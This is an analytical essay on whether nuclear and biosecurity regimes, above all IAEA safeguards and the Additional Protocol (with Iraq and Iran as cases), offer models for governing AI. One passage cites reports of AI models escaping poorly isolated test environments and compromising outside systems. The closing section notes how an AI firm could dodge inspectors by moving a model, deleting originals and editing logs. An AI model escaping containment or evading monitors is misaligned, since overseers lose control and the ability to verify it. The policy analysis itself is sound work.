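# The case that nuclear and biosecurity institutions can adapt to AI

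## The claim, the objections, and how the cases are judged

Nuclear and biosecurity institutions are the treaties, agencies and national rules by which governments try to keep nuclear material and dangerous pathogens from causing mass harm. Most date from the decades after the Second World War, and governments have since rewritten several of them, usually after an event that the old rules had failed to catch. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Historians, diplomats and arms-control specialists have argued since then over whether the history of nuclear and biological regulation is any guide to governing AI.

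Political scientists use the word *regime* for the treaties, rules, agencies and habits by which states govern a particular hazard. The nuclear regime centres on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, recounts that President Eisenhower, who proposed the agency in 1953, wanted to share civilian nuclear technology, slow the spread of the bomb, and make a risky technology respectable. The agency still both promotes and polices nuclear power. It polices through *safeguards*, in which inspectors measure nuclear material in civilian plants and compare the results with the state's reports to check that none has been diverted to weapons.

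The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency founded in 1948, has no comparable inspectorate. Its main legal instrument against epidemics is the International Health Regulations, binding rules on detecting and reporting health threats that cross borders. Since their 2005 revision, these rules have been "all-hazards", meaning they cover any serious health threat, whatever its origin.

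*Dual-use research* is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm, such as an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily. No international agency oversees it. The US government oversees it largely through funding, and expects institutions that take federal money to review certain kinds of experiments for risk. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has never had inspectors.

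### The defenders' argument

A short form of the defenders' argument heads an essay in TIME by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical-weapons inspectorate in The Hague. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, name nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that "we have governed" before, and call for the same with AI. The step from uranium and viruses to software needs spelling out, though. It runs roughly like this:

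1. The nuclear and health regimes had rules that failed, and governments then changed the rules.
2. Governments changed the methods as well as the scope. Besides bringing more things under the rules, they changed how anyone finds out whether a country is keeping them.
3. Some of those methods do not depend on the physical nature of uranium or of a virus.
4. So governments can select the methods that suit AI, adapt them, and leave the rest.

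Few people on either side dispute that the rules failed and then changed. IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme in the late 1980s, which led to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a 1997 model that gives the agency wider rights to information and access. In *Going Nuclear?*, a 2023 defence of the nuclear precedent, Backovsky and Bryson also admit that the regime began with a failure. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, but the Soviet Union vetoed the American plan for it, and the IAEA was not founded until 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. Backovsky and Bryson do not think learning after a mistake is a poor outcome, but they record the other side's worry that a habit of learning only from crises could be disastrous with AI. That worry has some force, because the defenders' best evidence is of governments acting after something had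 gone wrong.

The distinction between method and scope matters because AI regulators would learn very little from a longer list of forbidden items. If the IAEA had responded to Iraq by adding a few materials to its accounts, that would have been a change of scope. Asking whether a country has undeclared facilities is a different method that requires different evidence, and someone might conceivably ask the same question about data centres.

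The case depends mostly on the premise that methods can be separated from the hazard they were built for. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines whether 24 of the agency's tools for *verification* (checking by evidence that a party does what it has agreed to do) have counterparts for AI. Many of the tools rely on measuring nuclear material, but several do not, including the collection of published information and the scheme under which states volunteer extra data. Krawec takes no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI". Backovsky and Bryson would instead borrow the agency's organisational structure: a secretariat with some protection from politics, enough technical skill to audit difficult sites, and the standing to contradict a powerful member, as the IAEA's director general did in 2003 when he told the Security Council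 that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that many other writers use nuclear history for its vocabulary and warnings rather than its tools or structure, which does not require the technologies to be closely alike.

"Use the toolkit" therefore covers several proposals, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another. For example, swabbing for traces of uranium is no use in a data centre, but a secretariat that governments cannot easily pressure would be useful in almost any field.

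### Revision, absorption and transfer

The word "adapt" hides a further ambiguity, since people use it for three different achievements.

*Revision* happens when a regime's members change its rules to deal better with the hazard it already governs. The Additional Protocol and the 2005 International Health Regulations are both revisions.

*Absorption* happens when a regime's staff and members deal with AI because it has changed the hazard they already govern. For example, the IAEA's safeguards department uses AI to review surveillance footage, and in January 2025 it brought 30 AI experts to Vienna to discuss, among other things, developments that could undermine safeguards. The hazard is still nuclear proliferation, but AI gives inspectors a new tool and may give one to anyone trying to cheat.

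*Transfer* happens when governments apply a regime's agency or tools to AI itself, for instance by requiring AI companies to declare their hardware to an international inspectorate as states declare uranium. Altman proposed transfer, and most of what people mean by an "IAEA for AI" is transfer too.

Defenders often cite revisions of existing institutions as evidence that the institutions' methods can be transferred to AI, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. When governments widened the IAEA's rights in the 1990s, the material was the same, the instruments for detecting it already worked, member states had long accepted inspectors in principle, and the inspectors knew what a weapons programme needs. Governments that attempted a transfer would have none of these advantages. They would have to show that a method still works without uranium to detect, and persuade states to join a new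 arrangement rather than amend an existing one.

Absorption does not prove transfer either. An inspector who uses AI to sift camera footage has not learned how to inspect the training of an AI model, though an agency that hires AI specialists to work on the footage would have some of the people it needs to inspect training.

A proven revision shows only that international bodies can change and how many years passed between a failure and a working remedy. The length of that delay may weaken the defenders' case as much as it helps.

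### The misfit objections

The case against transfer, or the *misfit objection*, took its present form in June 2023, within weeks of Altman's testimony. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepted that safeguards give real confidence about nuclear material but thought them a poor model for AI, mainly because nobody had yet established how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, put more weight on the technology. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, restated the case with more attention to computer chips. These critics and their allies make six objections, some stronger than others.

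**AI is software, so inspectors have little to measure.** Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Afina and Lewis point out that these materials have measurable signatures and that a routine inspection can detect even tiny traces. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy without limit, and many developers publish theirs. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, a summary of Stewart's article, lists this intangibility among his reasons.

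*Compute*, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems, is the most obvious thing to count, but AI Frontiers finds it inadequate. Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms keep improving what a given number of chips can do. These problems arise despite an apparent bottleneck in production, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the making of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, has similar doubts. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that he thinks an AI counterpart of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

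Backovsky and Bryson answer that digital technology is physical too. Computation takes space and energy, its infrastructure needs guarding much as a power station does, and American export controls on chips already resemble controls on some nuclear equipment. This is a good answer while a company is training a very large model, because an inspector has something to look at, but there is much less to inspect once the finished model has left the site as a file.

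**Private firms build AI.** Röhrlich, setting out the popular counterarguments, notes that states held most of the risky nuclear technology in the mid-1950s, whereas industry drives AI. Backovsky and Bryson reply that the IAEA audits private installations as well as public ones. It does, but through a government that has signed an agreement and is responsible for what happens on its territory. Auditing AI companies this way would depend on their governments, and here the nuclear precedent is less encouraging than its defenders acknowledge. Safeguards exist mainly to stop states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and the recognised nuclear powers open their civilian sites only as far as they choose. The AI companies of most concern are in the leading states, above all the United States, so an agency that worked like the IAEA would be strictest with the countries that matter least.

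**AI is a general-purpose technology.** Fission has peaceful uses, but its most significant application in world politics is the bomb, according to an AI Frontiers commentary, while AI has uses in nearly every sector and is not itself a weapon. The commentary also argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world. It compares AI to engines or electricity, where the advantage grows with performance and there is no single moment of acquisition for an inspector to prevent. The commentary accepts that a future superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could bring such a moment, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven.

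Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises centered on disagreement about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay, whereas critics assume that this line was clear from the start and that AI lacks one. Negotiators, lawyers and technical experts drew the nuclear line over many years, and governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were seldom the most foolproof. If that is right, the nuclear regime started in roughly the position AI is in today, without an obvious line.

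She seems right about the history, but it gives AI negotiators only part of what they need. Nuclear negotiators argued about limits on a scale that everyone understood, such as how far a country had enriched its uranium. AI negotiators who want to forbid "dangerous capability" must first agree on how to measure it.

**AI moves fast.** Hatz cites Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) as the source of the objection that AI develops faster than any institution can respond. Researchers usually measure AI's progress by the length of task a system can complete on its own, expressed as the time a skilled person would need for the same work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, uses data from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, to estimate that this length has doubled every 4.2 months on software tasks since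 late 2024. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also gives a doubling time of roughly four months, down from about seven. In its examples, a Claude model from March 2024 managed software tasks of about four minutes, one released a year later managed an hour and a half, and one released a year after that managed twelve hours.

If the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and about four-thousandfold during a rule change that takes four years. These figures are not forecasts. AISI warns that its own fitted curve for cyber tasks is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and its longest estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

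Newer evidence is mixed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's 5 November review of Anthropic's internal data. METR's staff concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to black out confidential material, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so readers must take much of the conclusion on trust. But the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than test tasks, citing data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. On his reading, the length of the real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations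 from METR's chart imply.

The dispute over measurement is itself a problem for a would-be AI inspectorate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because uranium does not become harder to measure over time.

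Even on Naam's view, AI changes over months, while treaties change over years. This is the only one of the six objections that applies to revision as well as transfer, because a regime that took its members a decade to repair has adapted, but too slowly for a technology like AI.

**States do not agree on the danger.** Stewart concludes from nuclear history that governments act together only after they agree that a threat is credible and agree on what it is. Afina and Lewis contrast the deep and well-founded fear of nuclear war after Hiroshima with AI, for which they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington, adds that a common position is hard to reach because the United States, the European Union and China already approach the digital world with different priorities (markets, rights and state control respectively).

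Röhrlich thinks the story of Hiroshima shocking world leaders into action is too simple. Several of the people who shaped the early nuclear order believed that they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and nuclear energy's prospects looked as uncertain to them as AI's do now. The evidence on AI has also changed since 2023. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the Report news agency's digest of a Reuters story, mentions AI models that got out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. Such incidents fall far short of showing an existential risk, but they make it harder to call the danger hypothetical. There is still no agreement on the remedy. In the same weeks that some 400 scientists asked for an international body, the EU's technology commissioner said that the existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

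**The old agencies enforce poorly.** Hatz finds this objection in work by Wasil (2024). In his annual report to the UN General Assembly in October 2026, the IAEA's director general said that inspectors must be able to return to Iran and that North Korea's growing programme has no IAEA oversight at all (Associated Press, carried by Boston 25 News as *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*). Afina and Lewis criticise the nuclear analogy but call the agency's safeguards record "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. They credit it with helping to reverse several cases of non-compliance, though not North Korea's. The two judgements are compatible, because inspectors can detect a breach but punishing it depends on what other governments are willing to do. An AI agency would depend on governments in the same way, whatever tools it borrowed.

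### How much the critics reject

The critics oppose less than their titles suggest once revision, absorption and transfer are distinguished. AI Frontiers recommends working through existing institutions and upgrading them, which is close to absorption. Afina and Lewis do not object to transfer itself, but would take their models from elsewhere: the US Food and Drug Administration's staged approval of new products, the European laboratory that tests genetically modified food, the telecommunications union whose members revise its rules at regular conferences, and the panel that assesses climate science.

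They also think the control of human gene editing and embryo research is worth studying, which points to a gap in the debate. The six objections are aimed at the nuclear agency, and several are weaker against the regimes for biology. People can send a virus's genome as a file. Biology is used throughout medicine and farming, private companies do a great deal of it, and a competent laboratory needs no scarce material to make a dangerous organism. In some respects, biological regimes are therefore a better test than nuclear ones of whether such institutions can be adapted to AI. The test could go against the defenders, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, perhaps partly because there is nothing convenient to count.

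### Five questions for each case

If the cases were all regimes that changed successfully, the selection alone would guarantee the defenders' opening premise, so the cases need to include a treaty that did not change. Each case also needs to be judged by the same questions, which can come from the objections.

1. **What exposed the gap?** It may have been a disaster, a cheat whom inspectors caught late, or specialists who saw the weakness before anyone exploited it. Only the last kind of case helps to answer the worry that AI may not allow a second attempt.

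2. **How long did the change take?** Two clocks matter here, one from the failure to the adoption of a new text and one from the text to its working in practice. Diplomats tend to quote the first. A voluntary agreement can be years old before the countries of most concern accept it, if they ever do.

3. **What changed in scope, evidence and powers?** Scope is what the rules cover. Evidence is what officials may use to judge whether someone is keeping them: a state's own declaration, a sample, a press report, a tip from another government. Powers are what officials may then do, from asking a question to entering a building. A regime may gain a great deal on one of these and nothing on the others, and a method is a candidate for transfer only if the evidence it relies on has some equivalent in AI.

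4. **Who stayed outside?** Some governments refuse to sign, some sign and withhold access, and some actors, such as a privately funded laboratory under a rule that applies only to public money, were never within reach. For AI the last group could include the most important developers.

5. **Did the change hold at its next test?** Rules that governments write after one failure often fit that failure very well. The better evidence comes from the next crisis, when a state with something to hide, or an outbreak that a government would prefer not to report, meets the new rules for the first time.

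## Nuclear inspections after Iraq: the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol is the revision that matters most to the dispute about AI because it gave inspectors tasks besides measuring uranium and plutonium. Its changes are clearest when compared with the earlier rules, which Iraq evaded.

### Counting declared material

Those rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model agreement usually called INFCIRC/153. Each government that gives up nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign an agreement based on it. The state first sends the agency a list of all its civilian nuclear material. It then keeps accounts for each "material balance area", usually a plant or part of one, reports changes in the stock within about a month, and periodically counts what is physically there. Inspectors compare the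 reports with the plant's own records and take their own measurements and samples. They also use cameras and seals so they don't have to measure everything again at each visit.

At the end of a period, the inspectors do a sum for each area:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − counted closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant begins the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60, ships out 75 and counts 104 at the end. It should have 105, so one kilogram is unaccounted for. This can happen without theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. The agency therefore reports the missing amount with its margin of error, and inspectors worry when the amount exceeds the margin.

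Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium in which that isotope makes up at least 20%), as enough for one weapon. Both figures allow for waste in manufacture. At very large plants, measurement error can exceed these amounts. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the margin of error is 80 kilograms, or ten weapons' worth. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely heavily on cameras and permanent instruments as well as material accounting. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the agency and the Japanese government jointly run an on-site laboratory, according to *IAEA6月理事会*, a statement to the agency's board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026).

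The negotiators of the 1972 text gave inspectors limited powers. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. The state must approve each inspector, and if it rejects one, the agency must propose another. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed beforehand with the state, and they usually give between a day and a week of notice. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan had worried that foreign inspectors would pick up commercial secrets, and AI companies would share that worry.

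Even so, the text gave the agency a right and a duty to see that safeguards covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, not only what the state declared. If a state's information was inadequate, the agency could ask for a "special inspection" of other places. But the state had to agree to the extra access, unless the Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the agency, decided that the matter was urgent. In practice inspectors mostly checked declarations, and the IAEA has since acknowledged that this was its system's main focus until the 1990s.

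### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had signed a safeguards agreement, and inspectors went about twice a year to its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. The fuel was always there. In other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium. They mainly used a 1940s method that separates isotopes with very large magnets, which the United States had long ago abandoned as wasteful. Iraq was also building full-size plants elsewhere. The uranium for this work was not part of the stock the inspectors counted, so their accounts balanced.

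Inspections ordered by the Security Council after the Gulf War, rather than safeguards inspections, exposed the programme. In April 1991 the Council required Iraq to surrender its weapons programmes and let inspectors go wherever they asked. In June a team working from intelligence photographs caught up with a convoy of trucks that was carrying the magnets away. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team photographed the convoy, and in July Iraq admitted having the magnets. Four years later it also admitted that, after invading Kuwait, it had planned to seize the safeguarded reactor fuel and quickly make one bomb from it between inspections.

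A war over Kuwait therefore exposed the gap, and the inspectors who documented it had rights that no government would grant in peacetime, so Iraq is poor evidence that the nuclear regime notices its own failures. North Korea is a slightly better example, because the inspectors' own laboratory work contradicted its declaration. According to *Additional Protocol* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2024), the agency discovered in 1992 that North Korea had diverted plutonium at a declared reactor and concealed this during inspections. In 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected hidden waste, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Special inspections were the only tool in the 1972 text for reaching undeclared sites, and they failed the first time a state resisted.

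### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the agency's staff began a review of safeguards, called Programme 93+2 because they meant to finish it in two years. They sorted their ideas by whether existing agreements already allowed them.

The existing rules already allowed a good deal. Inspectors could swab surfaces anywhere they had a right to enter, and a laboratory could then test the swabs for microscopic particles of enriched uranium or plutonium. The 1972 text permitted any objective method that had proved technically feasible. It also permitted some routine inspections without notice, which the agency had seldom used. Analysts in Vienna could use published material and information from other governments. In 1992 the board decided that states should hand over the plans of a new plant when they decided to build it, instead of about six months before nuclear material arrived. The board made these changes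 quickly because they did not need to be ratified.

The rest involved wider duties, which the board could not impose on countries that had already signed because the 1972 text requires both parties to agree to any amendment. In May 1997 the board approved a model protocol, INFCIRC/540, and left each government to decide whether to sign.

A state that signs has to tell the agency much more. It describes every building on its nuclear sites, whatever the building is for, and reports its uranium mines. It reports research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It also reports the factories that make sensitive equipment, such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and its exports of such equipment. For some private research that the government neither funds nor controls, it has to make a reasonable effort to find out and report. None of this information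 would appear in material accounts, and much of it is about people and machines.

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can ask to see places that the old agreements did not let them visit. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, according to the James Martin Center, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can look around, read records, use radiation detectors and take swabs. Sampling over a wide area to search for a plant at an unknown location still needs approval from the IAEA's board.

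The protocol also gives the state some protection. Under "managed access", the state may cover equipment or keep inspectors out of some areas to protect trade secrets, maintain safety or keep knowledge useful to bomb-makers from spreading, as long as it gives the agency another way to settle its question. The agency may not check every declaration as a matter of routine. When it doubts something a state has said, it normally has to ask for an explanation before requesting access.

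The recognised nuclear powers wrote easier terms for themselves. The American protocol exempts activities of direct national security significance, and the Russian and Chinese protocols give inspectors no physical access to any facility.

### An undeclared workshop under both sets of rules

Suppose a country has one power reactor and a fuel plant, both under safeguards. Its government rents an industrial building in a suburb, has a metalworking firm make centrifuge parts, and plans to enrich uranium from its own mines.

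Under the 1972 rules alone, the government breaks no rule for a long time. It has no duty to report the metalworking firm, and mining lies outside safeguards. It need not declare the building while the engineers are still assembling machines and no uranium has arrived. It first breaks the rules when the engineers process uranium to a purity suitable for enrichment and the government does not declare it. Inspectors keep visiting the reactor and the fuel plant, where nothing is missing, so the sum comes out close to zero every time. If another government passes on a tip, the agency can ask for a special inspection, as it did in North Korea, but the government can refuse and wait while the board debates the refusal.

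With the protocol in force, the breach comes much earlier, because the government has to declare the metalworking firm as soon as it makes centrifuge parts. A government that wants a secret plant will leave the firm out, but it then has to keep its account consistent with evidence it does not control, such as another country's report of selling special steel to the firm, a satellite picture of a new electricity supply, or a scientific article by an engineer whose employer does not officially exist. An analyst who spots a mismatch can question the government. If the answer is poor, inspectors can arrive the next day to take swab samples.

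The government can still shroud the machines or clean the rooms, but enrichment scatters particles that are too small to see and very hard to remove completely. Its best option is to refuse entry, though that shows the board where to look. The method has two weaknesses. The analyst needs a first clue, because the agency has no general right to search suburbs. And if inspectors arrive before the uranium does, they will find nothing on the swabs and will have to decide what the machines are for by examining them and asking questions.

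### Judging the state as a whole

The IAEA used to set similar inspection goals for similar plants in every country. From the late 1990s its staff moved towards what they came to call the state-level concept, in which they ask whether everything they know about a country fits together, and inspect more where it does not. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes a comprehensive evaluation of all relevant information as essential to that judgement. Where the agency has enough access and finds nothing wrong, it draws a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and can then cut back routine visits.

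In 2012, a group of governments led by Russia objected to the state-level concept. They said the IAEA's staff had developed it without a clear mandate from member states. They also feared that relying on judgement would allow political bias that uniform criteria had prevented, and that intelligence from a few rich countries would decide who came under suspicion. The secretariat gave assurances in 2014 that the concept gave it no new legal rights. In a 2024 General Conference resolution, member states again noted that the IAEA applies safeguards according to the terms of each agreement.

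Brazil objects more narrowly to treating a voluntary protocol as the standard for the whole system, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project that reports on disarmament each year. Brazil has a legal point, since a protocol that every diplomat calls the standard is not fully voluntary. The objection about intelligence is harder to dismiss than the secretariat's assurances suggest, because a government accused by a foreign spy service may never see the evidence. An inspectorate that judged AI developers from scattered clues would face the same dispute, probably sooner.

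### Who has joined, and who has not

By June 2026, 140 states had both an ordinary safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the Japanese mission told the IAEA's board. The IAEA (2025) counted 138 a year earlier, plus six protocols held by the five recognised nuclear powers and India. If those six are still in force, the total is now 146. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) welcomes Guinea and Somalia, which brought their protocols into force this year. At the end of 2024, 47 states had an ordinary agreement but no protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

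Which states lack an Additional Protocol matters more than how many have one. In October 2024, the James Martin Center listed eight states with significant nuclear activities that had not begun to negotiate a protocol: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Venezuela. Iran, Belarus, Algeria and Malaysia had signed protocols but not brought them into force. Egypt refuses new obligations until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the region agrees to ban nuclear weapons.

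The new rules were therefore written quickly but adopted slowly. The model text came six years after the discovery in Iraq. Iraq's own protocol came into force in October 2012, twenty-one years after the discovery, and the number of states with one is still rising slowly nearly thirty years after the model text. Once a protocol is in force, the agency must still evaluate the country before it can draw the broader conclusion. *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (Hiroshima for Peace, 2024) reports that the agency drew that conclusion for 74 countries for 2022. The EU's figure in June 2026 was 75, with evaluations of another 63 countries unfinished. The total had risen by one in about three years, although several more states had joined the protocol in that time.

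### Iran

Iran has tested the new rules harder than any other country. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The following year inspectors became interested in Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges, much as in the imaginary case above. Iran at first refused to let them take samples there. By the time it agreed, in August 2003, it had renovated the building, but the inspectors' swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium.

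Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it provisionally, without ratifying it, until the board reported the country to the Security Council in February 2006. The Congressional Research Service, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, counts six Council resolutions that followed. In July 2015 Iran accepted the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with six powers that limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It resumed applying the protocol in January 2016.

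The protocol did produce results over the next five years. Inspectors sampled three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites and found particles of processed uranium, although Iran kept them out of two of the three for months. Iran complained that the requests for access rested on documents that Israeli agents had stolen from a warehouse in Tehran, which is a clear example of the objection about intelligence. But the particles were real, and checking the totals of declared material would not have led inspectors to those places.

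President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. On 15 February 2021 Iran wrote to the agency that it would stop applying the protocol on 23 February, according to a timeline by KVIA, an American television station. Iran remained bound by its ordinary safeguards agreement, and inspectors went on measuring uranium at the declared plants, but they could no longer go elsewhere on short notice. The questions about the particles were still unresolved on 12 June 2025, when the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The UK government (2025) told the meeting that Iran had had six years to resolve them. The resolution set no date for reporting to the Security Council, to give Iran a last chance to cooperate.

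Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined later, and the strikes lasted until 24 June. The agency stopped all inspections in Iran for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA, 2025). It had a very good estimate of Iran's most dangerous material, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% as of 13 June 2025. Libnanews, in *Iran* (2026), cautions against reading that figure as a current inventory. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough uranium-235 for about ten weapons if Iran enriched the material further. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check where it is since the attack.

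Inspectors returned for a while. In September 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on an arrangement for inspections, and in November Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites. The board then passed a resolution demanding full access and information about the uranium, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, and Iran ended the Cairo arrangement (NIAC, *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution Presses Iran for Transparency*). In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that ordinary safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). A new war began at the end of that month.

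In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). China and Russia objected (Savage Minds, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). That month, inspectors spent four days at the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026) calls this the only visit since the 2025 strikes, which conflicts with what Grossi told the board in November 2025. The Bushehr visit may be the only one since the second war began.

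In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency admits that it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted declared material, a basic safeguards task since 1972. Libnanews rightly adds that a failure to verify is no evidence of diversion. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Savage Minds reports that Iran also argues that wartime inspections would gather intelligence for the next attack. Whatever Iran's motives, an inspector's notes on the state of a bombed tunnel could be useful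 to an air force.

A new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how much the agency has lost. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors arranged to visit the next day. The bombing prevented the visit, and Libnanews reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran had followed the board's 1992 decision on early plans, inspectors would have had the design as soon as Iran decided to build. Iran says it stopped applying that decision in 2021, along with the protocol. The agency replies that no state can drop the decision unilaterally.

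The Additional Protocol only partly succeeded in its next test, in Iran. Its inspection methods worked whenever Iran allowed them. But Iran withdrew its consent, which it could do because the protocol was voluntary and Iran had never ratified it. Then war ended Iran's cooperation, and even the older, compulsory rules stopped working.

### Verification and the bombing

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the bombing of Iran. He supports creating such an agency and thinks chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. In his view, it would need access to the largest data centres and enough credibility for almost everyone to accept its findings. The real IAEA arguably has comparable access and credibility, yet Iran was bombed even though he thinks nobody seriously doubted the agency's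 main conclusions. He concludes that sound verification may be necessary but will not settle what to do about a country that refuses to follow the rules.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can see large-scale enrichment far more easily than a decision to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. He expects that an AI inspection agency could monitor the ten largest data centres but would struggle to monitor the top thousand, or to find out whether a company had quietly switched off a safety feature that was slowing it down. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. He thinks the equivalent delay for some dangerous changes to an AI system might be minutes or even seconds, though he says nobody knows yet.

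Brundage's main point is right, but Iran is a messier example than he allows. Verification there was no longer sound by June 2025. Inspectors had gone four years without the protocol, and the board had just declared Iran's answers about undeclared material inadequate, so the attackers could point to real gaps in what the agency knew. This makes it hard to tell whether the bombing shows the limits of verification or the effect of weakening it. Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened had the 2015 deal survived. That deal combined inspections with agreed limits on enrichment, so inspectors' measurements showed whether Iran was within those limits. Without them, everyone could accept the figure of 440.9 kilograms and still disagree about whether it justified a war. AI has no agreed limits yet, and if an inspectorate started work before governments had agreed on some, they could dispute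 the significance of its findings indefinitely.

### How far this answers the intangibility objection

Since the Additional Protocol was introduced in 1997, nuclear inspectors have done more than measure uranium. States that adopt the protocol must also report research that involves no nuclear material and factories that have never handled any. Analysts compare these reports with trade records, photographs and scientific papers, and look for inconsistencies. An inspectorate could check a company's account of its data centres and chips in the same way. Critics who say nuclear inspection works because uranium, unlike software, can be weighed are wrong if they mean that inspection has to start with a physical material.

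But the Additional Protocol is a limited precedent for AI. The equipment on its lists is specialised, and few people buy centrifuge rotors for non-nuclear purposes, whereas the same chips can run a weather model or a dangerous AI model. The research declarations are also the weakest part of the nuclear system, because an engineer who designs a warhead on a computer leaves no material for inspectors to swab. The nuclear regime has never dealt well with knowledge and decisions, which make up Brundage's last mile and most of the problem for AI.

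Nuclear inspections also still depend on physical evidence. In Iran, exiles, spies and photographs provided the clues, but inspectors usually confirmed them with uranium particles collected on cotton swabs. A day's notice is acceptable in nuclear inspections because a day is too short to remove such traces. At Kalaye Electric, even several months were not enough. An AI company with a day's notice could move a model to another country, delete the original and edit its own computer logs, which would hold the main traces.

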